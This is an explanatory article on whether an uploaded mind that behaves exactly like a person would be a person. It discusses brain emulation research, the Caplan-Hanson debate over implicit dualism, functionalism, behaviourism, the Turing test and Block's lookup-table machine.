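# Is an Uploaded Mind That Behaves Exactly Like a Person a Person? The Charge of Implicit Dualism

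## What are an uploaded mind, a person and dualism?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a particular person's brain into a computer. An *upload*, which some authors call a whole brain emulation or an "em", is a running program that would start from the structure and state of that brain and continue from there. No upload of a human being exists, but the case interests philosophers because it separates human behaviour from the living tissue that has always produced it.

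Suppose an upload says and does everything that the original person would. Some people would still deny that it is a person. According to one argument, they must be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a mind has a non-physical ingredient that copying left behind. This is the charge of implicit dualism. Dualism is the family of views on which minds are not wholly physical. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the upload shares with the original person and on what each theory of mind requires.

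### How an upload would be made

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model built from both. Researchers record activity while the animal is alive, using electrodes or fluorescent molecules that light up when neurons are active. Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software then aligns the pictures and traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a list of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another).

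A connectome alone is not enough to run a simulation. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it gives the number of connections but omits how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes and how each neuron responds electrically. Modellers have to measure or guess these. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, used one of the simplest methods. Each simulated neuron has a single voltage, which leaks back towards a resting value. When a connected neuron fires, the voltage shifts by a fixed amount (0.18 millivolts in the male fly) for each synapse between the two, up or down depending on the chemical the sending neuron releases. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires. The computer updates every neuron this way at each small time step. Richer models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let ions through its membrane, and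 Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* also counts some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems as necessary. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body to supply its inputs and carry out its outputs.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes scanning, which reads out the state of one brain, from learning how the parts of brains function in general. The general knowledge would apply to every brain, so only the scan would make the resulting emulation an upload of a particular individual.

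By December 2026 nobody had faithfully emulated a whole animal, though researchers had run simplified models of entire small nervous systems. For the worm *C. elegans*, the volunteer project OpenWorm has coupled all 302 neurons to a simulated body for 15 milliseconds of crawling. A later model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement in a closed loop with its surroundings, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of the complete nervous system. In September 2026 Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. Muñoz Arias ran that map (166,700 neurons) and a female fly's (155,858)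 in simulated bodies. Both simulated flies extended the proboscis to sugar and resisted a push on a leg, but neither could walk on six legs or fly stably without added controllers. Mammals are much further off. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reported that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, and that people had fully checked 104 neurons in a similar piece of human cortex. A whole human brain has 86 billion neurons, and images of it at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes). Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates that a full emulation is three to eight years away for a fly or a larval zebrafish and "a few decades" away for a human being.

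### Four grades of sameness

The claim that an upload behaves exactly like a person can mean several things. Suppose Helen has broken her wrist. A nurse asks whether she is in pain, and she says yes, especially when she turns her hand.

The weakest grade is *the same observed behaviour*, which means that a system matches Helen on the occasions when somebody checked. A tape recording could do this for one question. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up.

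A dispute in spring 2026 over whether a fly had been uploaded shows how little this grade establishes. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons connected to a virtual body. In Eon's video the fly walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats, and the company's chief executive announced that they had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the body came with ready-made controllers for walking and grooming. A short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* also rejects the announcement. Eon's own post acknowledges that the company chose some of the links between brain and body by hand.

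More careful experiments have the same problem. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a fly's wiring in a virtual body without any training. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, but only 18% when they scrambled the wiring. Muñoz Arias rebuilt what appears to be the same system and traced the navigation to a hand-written rule, to which the network contributed a single number. Scrambling the network would spoil that number, so the drop to 18% is compatible with the rule controlling the navigation. A matching performance, even with a sensible control, can therefore leave the source of the behaviour in doubt.

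*Behavioural identity* is far more demanding. A system is behaviourally identical to Helen if it gives the same outputs as she would to every possible series of inputs. This includes what she would say if the nurse spoke French, if her wrist went numb or if a stranger offered her money to deny the pain, even if none of these things ever happens. Brains are noisy, and Helen might word her answer differently on a second run, so the definition is best read in terms of probabilities. For every history of inputs, each possible output must be as likely from the system as from her. No finite test could confirm this, so one could only infer it from knowing how the system works. But the definition places no condition on how the system works, and an unimaginably large table of stored replies could in principle satisfy it.

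*The same causal organisation* does place a condition on a system's inner workings. In Helen, damage to the wrist sets off nerve signals, which cause a state that seizes her attention, makes her hold the arm still and gives her the belief that her wrist hurts. That belief, together with her wish to be honest, makes her say "yes". A *functional isomorph* of Helen is a system whose parts have the same pattern of causes and effects, in enough detail to determine behaviour. Each of Helen's states has a counterpart in the system that plays the same causal role. How much detail this requires is unknown. Modelling single neurons may be enough, or the model may have to include particular proteins, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question of their field. They also reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causes within the brain, and call a model that matches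 only the outputs a "simulation". Philosophers tend to use "simulation" for both.

The difference between behaving identically and sharing the same organisation matters because a theory of consciousness can depend on it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), for instance, allows two systems with indistinguishable behaviour and self-reports to differ in what they feel, provided that their inner structure differs in a relevant way.

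The last is *the same physical matter*, which means a copy of Helen with the same kinds of atoms in the same arrangement. Philosophers call this a physical duplicate. It would not contain Helen's own atoms.

| System | Same observed behaviour | Same behaviour for all inputs | Same causal organisation | Same matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on Helen's diary | On familiar topics | No | No | No |
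| Vast table of stored replies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ideal upload of Helen | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the usual view | No |
| Atom-for-atom copy of Helen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An upload is *ideal* if the scan missed nothing that matters and the model is correct. It differs from Helen in its *substrate*, the material a mind runs on or consists in. The upload's substrate is silicon chips. The table says "on the usual view" because some philosophers deny that a program on an ordinary computer has the organisation of the brain it models. They think the program only represents that organisation, as a weather model represents a storm.

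### The main theories of mind

*Physicalism* is the view that everything, minds included, is physical or follows entirely from the physical facts. If physicalism is true, an exact physical duplicate of our world must also match it in every mental respect. Helen's upload is not a physical duplicate of Helen, so physicalism alone does not settle whether the upload matches her mentally.

The *mind-brain identity theory*, which U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended in the 1950s, is a form of physicalism. Its supporters hold that mental states are brain states, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. On this view, Helen's pain is a certain kind of activity in her neurons, so a machine without neurons cannot be in the same state.

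*Behaviourism*, in philosophy, is the view that having a mind is nothing more than behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. On this view, Helen's pain is her tendency to wince, to guard the wrist and to answer "yes". A behaviourally identical system has all of those tendencies.

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other inner states, whatever the system is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that in turn causes distress, wincing and a wish for the pain to stop. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists consider how the system is organised inside.

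*Substance dualism* is the view that a mind is a non-physical thing. René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, held that the mind and body act on each other. A brain scan would not detect such a mind, and it is a separate question whether a new one would become attached to the running copy.

*Property dualism* is the view that only physical things exist, but some of them have non-physical mental properties. On this view, the hurtfulness of Helen's pain is a real feature of her brain that even a complete physical description would leave out. Laws of nature may still tie such features to what the brain does.

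Being a dualist or a physicalist does not settle whether someone thinks an upload would have experiences. A property dualist may believe that the laws tie experience to causal organisation, in which case an ideal upload would have experiences like Helen's. An identity theorist may doubt this, despite being a physicalist. The identity theory is a *substrate-based view*, a view on which the right behaviour and organisation are not enough for a mind because the material or its physical powers also matter. Functionalism is officially neutral about physicalism, since a functionalist would have to count a soul as being in pain if it could play the causal role of pain.

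### What is conceivable and what the laws of nature allow

Much of the argument about minds relies on imagined cases, which can be possible in more than one sense. A spaceship that travels faster than light is conceivable, because its description contains no contradiction, but the laws of nature forbid it.

An atom-for-atom copy of Helen that said "yes, it hurts" but felt nothing would be what philosophers call a *zombie*. Many property dualists think that zombies are conceivable and conclude that experience is something over and above the physical. They usually add that zombies will never exist in our world, because its laws of nature link brains like Helen's to experience. So being able to imagine an upload without experience does not show that a real upload would lack it. Nor does the fact that two things always occur together under our laws show that they are the same thing.

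Most physicalists say that a being with all of Helen's physical features could not lack her pain, whatever the laws of nature were, while the dualist thinks that only the laws we happen to have rule out such a zombie. Physicalists often compare pain with water. People could once conceive that water was a simple element, but that was impossible, since water is H₂O and nothing else could have been water. In the same way, these physicalists say, a zombie seems possible because we don't know what pain is.

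Engineers would build an upload in this world, under its actual laws. A physicalist and a property dualist could therefore agree about whether Helen's upload feels pain and still disagree about whether zombies are possible.

### Conscious, a person, the same person

*Phenomenal consciousness* is felt experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. Whether the upload feels pain when it answers "yes, it hurts" is a question about phenomenal consciousness.

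Whether the upload is a *person* is a separate question, and the word has two uses. Sometimes it means a being with the standing that adult humans normally have, so that others may not own it or switch it off when they please. Sometimes it means a being with the capacities that are supposed to give it this standing. Reasoning and self-awareness are common candidates. Consciousness is not enough in either sense, since a mouse presumably feels pain but hardly anybody calls it a person. Whether a being without any experience could be a person is more contentious, and the answer depends on which capacities personhood requires.

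A third question is whether the upload is *the same person as Helen*, so that she would survive as the upload if her body died. Two things can be exactly alike and still be separate. If the upload started to run while Helen lay in her hospital bed, the nurse could talk to each of them, and on the view in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* there would be two conscious processes, as there are in two similar brains. Other philosophers hold that a person continues wherever the memories do, which makes the upload a better candidate for being Helen. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, found them divided over whether an emulation would be a genuine revival. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of somebody who was keen on the idea would, by definition,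 still be keen on it. That is true, so the emulation's own testimony could not settle the matter. Some definitions of uploading include an answer. In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an uploaded fly would in some sense be the original fly. Defining an upload simply as a running copy of a brain leaves the question open. Helen's upload might be a person without being Helen, as her identical twin would be, and the charge of implicit dualism concerns only whether the upload is conscious and whether it is a person.

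## How does the charge of implicit dualism run?

### Two economists and an upload

One of the clearest versions of the charge came out of a public argument between two friends, Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson, both economists at George Mason University. Hanson has a contract for cryonics, the freezing of a dead person's head or body in the hope of a later revival. In November 2009, Caplan recalled on the economics blog Econlib how disturbed he had been to learn that Hanson would count it as success if his neurons survived in good enough condition for somebody to upload him, even without a living body or brain. Caplan told him, "An upload is merely a simulation. It wouldn't be you." He then asked whether Hanson would still be alive if somebody blew off the biological Hanson's head with a shotgun while an upload of him was running. Hanson answered, "I'd say that I just got smaller."

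So far they were arguing about survival, which is a separate question from whether the upload has a mind. Hanson's written reply, *Philosophy Kills*, was mostly about what minds consist of. He argued that a person is the signals that brain cells send each other. Scientists have taken brains apart, and although they do not understand what every signal does, "There is no mysterious other stuff there." The body constantly replaces its atoms, and people do not notice, even when the new atoms are odd isotopes. People do notice certain drugs, but those change how the cells signal. Hanson concluded that much stranger replacement parts would make no difference either, as long as they sent each other the same signals. He added that any further ingredient scientists discovered would just be more stuff that exchanged signals with the rest.

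Caplan made two points in his answer, *A Philosophical Bet*. First, he argued that no physics textbook even tries to explain how firing neurons relate to his pain or his love for his children. Nobody can see pain through a microscope, and he thought Hanson had looked at the parts, failed to find pain there and declared it physical anyway. Second, he argued that taking neuroscience as seriously as Hanson claimed to would show that thoughts and feelings need a biological brain. Dissecting a brain gives no more reason to think that a simulation of it would be conscious than to think that the simulation could put out a fire, as a real brain could if poured over the flames.

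Only the complaint about pain and microscopes concerns dualism. A strict physicalist could agree that minds need biological brains. But that claim is a weak argument against uploads. Every mind neuroscientists have studied belonged to a brain, but nobody has ever had a human upload to study, so Hanson would expect the same record.

A few days later Patri Friedman, an advocate of self-governing communities at sea, made the charge of implicit dualism explicitly in the comments on Econlib. He wrote that any dualist philosophy amounts to believing in a soul, which he considered no different from believing in fairies and witches. In his view, someone who believes in God can think biological brains are special, but an atheist who believes in a "secret sauce" that scanning and simulation could not replicate is "just not logically coherent".

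The two economists returned to the subject in 2016, when Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by uploads. According to *Caplan on Age of Em*, the book makes no philosophical claims about them. Caplan replied on Econlib that Hanson only pretended to avoid the issue, since a book that says so little about biological humans makes sense only if uploads are conscious. He also asked Hanson to rate some possible futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave 5 to a future that reaches the age of uploads, and 4.9 to the same future if biological humans die out a year later. To Caplan, as he wrote on Econlib, human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, however many uploads there were. Hanson commented that this horror makes sense only to people who reserve consciousness and moral value for creatures "made of many atoms whose nuclei have exactly eight protons". He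 called that a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". (An atom with eight protons is oxygen, which makes up most of the human body's weight.)

Hanson's joke is a different accusation from Friedman's. Friedman thinks that people who reject uploads believe in something non-physical. Hanson is mocking people who care about an arbitrary physical feature, such as the number of protons in an atom. Someone who thought that consciousness required oxygen would have a strange theory, but not a dualist one, so the two accusations can't both be true of the same missing ingredient.

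### Who is the charge aimed at?

The charge of dualism adds nothing new in Caplan's case, since he calls his own philosophy of mind dualist in *A Philosophical Bet*. He had already defended a view he called "entity-dualism" in *Solving the Mind-Body Problem*, a 1992 term paper for a class by the philosopher John Searle. On this view, the brain causes the mind, but the mind is a separate thing with no mass and no extension in space. He compared the two to a foundation and the building that stands on it. He declined the name "substance dualism" because philosophers often reserve "substance" for what can exist all by itself, and he thought a mind could not exist without a brain. But he believed the mind is a non-physical thing, which makes him a substance dualist in the broader sense.

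Even Caplan's dualism does not explain why he rejects uploads. If a brain can cause a non-physical mind, perhaps a running upload can too. His 1992 paper suggests it may be a brute fact, like gravity, that a working brain comes with a mind. To deny that working chips also come with one, he needs a further premise about what only biological brains can do. Hanson overlooks this in *Beware Concept Intuitions*, where he traces Caplan's confidence to an intuition that nothing could be both mind and matter. That intuition alone counts against brains as much as against computers, since both are matter.

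Anyone who holds Caplan's version of dualism should also doubt that a mindless upload could behave exactly like a person. Caplan thought that the mind and the brain act on each other. If Helen's non-physical mind helps to move her tongue when she says that her wrist hurts, a perfect scan of her brain would miss one of the causes of her behaviour. The copy should therefore behave differently from her, unless it acquired a mind of its own.

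The charge matters more for people who consider themselves physicalists and still reject uploads, as Searle did. According to Caplan's paper, Searle held that the brain causes the mind and that the mind is a physical feature of the brain, much as liquidity is a feature of water. He did not think that running a program was enough to produce a mind, and he accused his opponents of being the real dualists. The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a similar position on AI in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). If the charge is sound, such physicalists hold contradictory beliefs.

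### The argument in steps

Friedman's comment leaves most of the reasoning out. Applied to Helen and her upload, the full argument goes like this:

1. The upload is behaviourally identical to Helen.
2. Whether a being is a person depends on its mental properties. Helen is a person, so anything with the same mental properties is a person too.
3. Physicalism is true, so there cannot be a mental difference without a physical difference.
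4. The only physical difference between Helen and the upload is their substrate.
5. A physical difference that makes no difference to behaviour makes no difference to whether there is a mind, or to what the mind is like.
6. Therefore the upload has the same mental properties as Helen, and it is a person.

Premise 5, the *bridging premise*, makes the argument valid. Suppose the upload lacked Helen's pain. By physicalism, this mental difference would require a physical difference, and the only one is the substrate. But the substrate makes no difference to behaviour, so by the bridging premise it makes no difference to the mind. The upload therefore cannot lack her pain.

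Anyone who denies this argument's conclusion, that the upload is a person, must reject at least one premise. For the sake of argument, everybody grants that the upload behaves like Helen, that persons are persons because of their minds, and that only the material differs. If the bridging premise is left unstated, physicalism seems to be the only premise left to reject, so the sceptic looks like a dualist. But the sceptic can instead reject the bridging premise, which doesn't require believing in anything non-physical.

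### What physicalism leaves open

The phrase "no mental difference without a physical difference" expresses what philosophers call *supervenience*. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates it with a forger who copies an El Greco painting down to the position of every molecule. The forgery must have the same shapes and colours as the original, because these supervene on a painting's microscopic physical features. Its price can differ, because price also depends on who painted it.

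In the same way, a physicalist must say that an atom-for-atom copy of Helen shares her pain. But supervenience guarantees nothing about a copy in a different material, such as her upload. The upload is less like the forgery than like a photograph of the painting on a screen, which may look the same from across the room but has no paint in it.

The gap is easy to see if the two claims stand next to each other:

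- *Physicalism:* if two things differ mentally, they differ physically.
- *What the argument requires:* if two things differ mentally, they differ in behaviour.

Helen and her upload behave alike but differ physically, since she has neurons and it has chips. The claim about behaviour therefore rules out a mental difference between them, but physicalism alone does not. A physicalist who accepts the claim about behaviour accepts something much stronger than physicalism, because on her view any two things that behave differently must also differ physically, but many things that differ physically behave alike.

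Not every physical difference matters to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a washing machine and a paper bag are very different physically but exactly alike mentally, because neither has a mind. Helen presumably still has a mind after her hair turns grey. Physicalism by itself does not determine which physical differences matter, so the difference between neurons and chips may or may not matter.

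The same fault appears in an argument about watches, where nobody suspects dualism. Suppose a clockwork watch and a quartz watch always show the same time. Having a mainspring is an entirely physical matter, so two watches cannot differ in that respect without differing physically. These two do differ physically, but not in a way that affects the time they show. It does not follow that the quartz watch has a mainspring, and denying that it has one does not require believing in nonphysical mainsprings. Pain may be more like telling the time than like having a mainspring, but that needs an argument.

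The mistake is partly about zombies. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) distinguishes *physical zombies*, which are atom-for-atom copies of conscious people but lack consciousness, from *functional zombies*, which also lack consciousness and behave like conscious people but have a different substrate. Physicalists must reject the possibility of physical zombies, but the dispute is over whether they must also reject functional ones. The paper defends a form of idealism, on which matter is not fundamental, and holds that a conscious subject needs a living boundary that its metabolism keeps rebuilding. It therefore treats functional zombies as possible and physical zombies as impossible. Mind-brain identity theorists agree on both points, but for quite different reasons.

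The argument also doesn't need full physicalism. It is about an upload that engineers might build, so it is enough if the actual laws of nature rule out a mental difference without a physical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts some version of that claim, even followers of Descartes. A property dualist who also accepts the bridging premise can therefore use the argument, which is supposed to expose dualists, to conclude that Helen's upload feels pain. Chalmers (2014) takes nearly this position in *Mind Uploading*. He argues that complete knowledge of a brain's physical structure seems to leave open what its owner experiences, but he still thinks that a good enough upload would be conscious.

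Unlike Friedman, Hanson tries to fill the gap. In *Philosophy Kills* he writes that people never feel their parts, only the signals that pass between their cells. If that is true, replacing the parts while keeping the signals cannot take away any feeling. His evidence is that people don't notice when their atoms change. But the brain notices things by sending signals, so a replacement that kept every signal would go unnoticed even if it removed the feeling. We therefore cannot tell from the lack of complaints whether the feeling remains.

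### Defending the bridging premise

The quickest defence is behaviourism, which holds that, by definition, a difference that doesn't affect behaviour doesn't affect the mind. Using this defence would require proving that Helen's pain consists of nothing beyond her behaviour and dispositions. Proving that behaviour is good evidence of pain would not be enough, because good evidence can be present without the thing it usually indicates, as when a smoke machine produces smoke without fire. On Econlib, Caplan lists things, from diaries to video games, that express feelings without having any. A behaviourist can reply that none of them would respond as Helen does to every possible input, but must then accept that an enormous table of stored replies would have a mind if it did.

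A more popular defence is functionalism, which Hanson adopts in *Theories vs. Metaphors* when he insists that the mind is "literally" a signal processing system. Engineers can build the same signal processor out of different parts because a good design separates the signal from the device's other properties. A calculator's answers, for example, don't depend on the colour of its case or, within limits, on its temperature. Under Caplan's reply on Econlib, a commenter called vlad argued that everything the brain does is information processing, that the mind is the information stored in the brain, and that information does not depend on its substrate, so another device could hold the mind.

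As vlad noted, critics usually reject the first step. They think the brain does something besides process information, such as produce consciousness, and that copying the information would not copy this. That need not make them dualists, since brains also burn sugar and give off heat, which are entirely physical processes but not information processing. Caplan objected that Hanson used "signal processor" so broadly that even a rock would be one, in which case calling the brain one would tell us nothing about minds. One commenter, Lawrence D'Anna, answered that rocks lack the electrical properties of a signal processor, while another accepted that a rock is one, since computers simulate rocks all the time. Stephen Diamond raised a more serious difficulty. He doubted that evolution, working in small steps, would ever have separated the brain's signals cleanly from its material.

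*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a brain without that separation. A digital computer has neat levels, so a programmer can ignore the transistors. In a living brain, on the view the paper describes, processes at every scale, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, are so closely coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. If so, an upload on ordinary chips might have no mind even if functionalism is true, because the chips could not have the right organisation. A different machine, perhaps one with fluids and continuous currents, might have it.

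The functionalist defence also changes the argument. Two systems can behave identically but be organised differently, as Helen and the table of stored replies are. So the upload now has to be a functional isomorph of Helen, and the bridging premise has to be about physical differences that don't affect organisation. This change is reasonable, since someone copying a brain is trying to copy its organisation and not only its behaviour. But the functionalist must now show that such a copy is possible. Chalmers assumes this for the sake of his argument, but notes that the assumption would fail if a computer could not simulate what some part of the brain does. The functionalist must also show that the running program actually has the brain's organisation and doesn't merely describe it, as a person working through the same calculations with pencil and paper might seem to do.

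Above all, the charge requires felt experience to depend on organisation alone. Chalmers calls a property that depends only on organisation an *organisational invariant*. Being a computer is such a property, so a simulated computer is a computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm isn't wet because wetness depends on more than organisation. To argue that consciousness is also an organisational invariant, he imagines surgeons replacing a brain's neurons one at a time. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, regards this as the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on substrate, and tries to show how one can reject the argument.

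One can also defend the bridging premise without saying what a mind is. Perhaps nobody could know about or explain a mental difference that never showed in behaviour. Hanson writes in *Beware Concept Intuitions* that people learn everything they know that could have been otherwise, including what they know about themselves, through causal contact with the world. Suppose that Helen's neurons give her an ingredient of pain that chips lack, and that it makes no difference to anything she would ever say or do. She would say "yes, it hurts" with or without the ingredient, so her saying it is no evidence that she has it, and on Hanson's principle it is hard to see how she could find out. Yet Helen surely knows that her wrist hurts, so the pain she knows about cannot depend on such an ingredient.

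To make this work, Hanson would have to show that people know their own pains the same way they know about the weather. Many dualists deny this. They think Helen is directly aware of her pain, with no signal in between that could have arrived without the pain. Hanson allows that the theory of information behind his principle may be tentative.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a more modest case in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (June 2026). He distinguishes two views on which computers are made of the wrong material. On the first, computers will never match even a frog's abilities, because those abilities require something computers lack, such as metabolism. This view is compatible with the bridging premise, since it denies that an upload could behave like Helen. On the second, a computer could match a conscious animal in behaviour and general mental abilities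 and still feel nothing. Schwitzgebel argues that this view leaves consciousness with no important psychological role, which is possible but would need an argument. He also thinks it likely that intelligent aliens have evolved in many different materials. It would be a strange coincidence if only beings built like us were conscious, and anyone who accepts that some of those materials can support consciousness has to explain why silicon is different. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists a similar thought among the reasons for expecting conscious computers, that it would be parochial to rule out digital ones.

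These considerations put the burden of proof on the sceptic, but they do not establish the bridging premise. Anybody who opened the machine would see that Helen's upload runs on chips, but nobody can observe whether the chips matter. If no observation could settle that, then the person who says that the upload feels pain cannot check her answer either, and the natural conclusion is that we do not know. Going further requires a reason to prefer one answer when the evidence does not decide between them. Chalmers offers one. Nobody understands how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, so without a relevant difference between them he would by default allow that both can be. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats it as an empirical matter whether living tissue has features that no other material can replicate, so that default could change. A sceptic who rejects the default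 may believe more than the evidence supports, but she is still positing a physical property of neurons.

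## Is behaving exactly like a person enough to be one?

Behaviourism would make the bridging premise true by definition, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy it has few avowed supporters left. The idea behind it is still hard to give up, because people rely on behaviour when they deal with each other.

### How people know about other minds

The nurse sees Helen's face and hears her say "yes", but does not see her pain. The *problem of other minds* is the question of how the nurse can know that Helen is in pain, or has a mind at all. The usual answer is that she infers it from what Helen says and does. If that evidence is enough in Helen's case, it seems arbitrary to reject it for an upload that says and does the same things.

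*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) discusses an imaginary AI that nobody can tell from a person, even in a long and emotional exchange. It argues that anyone who treats this AI differently from a person must be relying on metaphysics, since the evidence is the same. It also argues that suspending judgement doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who is agnostic about the AI should also be agnostic about other people.

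This argument overlooks what the nurse knows about Helen besides her behaviour. Helen has a brain like the nurse's own and grew up from a baby as the nurse did, and the nurse knows from her own case that such a creature can feel pain. Helen's brain and upbringing are ordinary physical facts, so a person who gives them weight is still relying on evidence. It is less clear how much weight they deserve, because the nurse is generalising from a single case, and people credited each other with minds long before anybody knew what brains were for.

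In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their behaviour too. In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing wanted the test to replace the question of whether machines can think. He called the assumption that other people have minds a "polite convention". The American philosopher Ned Block reads the test as a behaviourist definition of intelligence. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, instead describes it as a test of thinking and stresses that Turing never claimed that a machine that passed would be conscious.

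The two readings differ over whether behaviour is evidence of a mind or is what having a mind consists of. If it is only evidence, it can mislead whoever is judging. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

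### Pain without pain behaviour

A behaviourist need not trust the judges. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who gave behaviourism its best-known defence, thought mental states were dispositions. A glass is brittle if it would break when struck, and on Ryle's view its brittleness is the fact that it breaks easily, not a hidden cause of the breaking. Helen's pain would likewise be a disposition to do things like wince, rather than something hidden that causes the wincing.

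*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) reviews the standard objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that what a mental state disposes people to do depends on their other mental states. If Helen's wrist hurts, but she wants to go home and believes that the nurse will keep her in if she admits it, she may say that her wrist is fine. A behaviourist therefore cannot say what pain disposes her to do without mentioning beliefs and desires, which behaviourism was also supposed to reduce to behaviour.

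Hilary Putnam imagined people he called super-Spartans, who feel pain but never wince or cry out. In the extreme version, they have lost even the disposition to show pain. They are still in pain, so pain cannot consist in pain behaviour. We can also imagine the reverse, perfect actors who show every sign of pain but feel none.

The super-Spartans do little to weaken the case for uploads. They show that there can be pain without the behaviour, while the charge of implicit dualism requires that the behaviour guarantee the mind. The actors weaken the case more, because they show that something could behave as if it were in pain and not be. But acting takes thought, so the actors at least have minds. Block noticed that the standard objections don't refute one behaviourist claim, and he devised a machine to refute it. The claim is that anything that can respond sensibly to whatever anybody might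 say to it must have some thought or reason, since it is hard to see how a system with none could pretend so well.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Suppose that the conversation lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block's programmers, who have as much time and money as they need, write down every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing they imagine how a particular person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine then does the following:

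1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.

It continues like this until the hour is up. Its replies make sense whatever the judge types, but Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

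A lookup table could control a body as well as a typed conversation. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of different inputs, as a digital camera does, so a larger table could cover everything such a being might see, hear or do. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a body controlled not by a brain but by a computer with a huge collection of spreadsheets. At each moment the computer finds the incoming sensory signal on the open sheet, carries out the movement listed next to it, and opens the sheet named in the third column. Because the open sheet depends on everything that has happened so far, the body seems to learn and remember. Programmers who filled in such a table for Helen would have built something that behaved exactly like her until the entries ran out.

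*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings. For example, a list of typed conversations from last year contains nothing about this morning's news, so the machine could not discuss it. Block answers that a castaway would not know the news either. Either way, the reply does not work against a table that matches Helen for every input, because its behaviour would be the same as hers.

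### Does the size of the table rescue behaviourism?

Nobody could build the machine, because its table would need too many entries. Suppose that a keyboard has 100 characters and a conversation lasts 1,000 keystrokes, which is less than a page of text. Each keystroke multiplies the number of possible conversations by 100, so the table would need 100^1,000, or 10^2000, entries. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each atom contained another universe of the same size, and so on, it would take 25 levels of universes to supply one atom per entry.

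Most of those entries are gibberish, but too many remain even without them. Block supposes an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful choices for each, which gives 10^1500 conversations. For comparison, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) cites an upper limit of roughly 10^122 bits for any observable process.

Block replies that the table's size does not matter, because behaviourism is a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent just means being able to respond sensibly, then an unintelligent thing that responds sensibly is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, rather than just too big to build. He adds that the table breaks physical laws about how much information fits into a given space, but no psychological laws. If matter were infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit inside a head.

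The artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon suggested a different solution. They saw the task of intelligence as avoiding this kind of explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the work. One could therefore define intelligence as responding sensibly *without* an exponential search, which would exclude the table. Block replies that anyone who adds this condition has given up behaviourism, since the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

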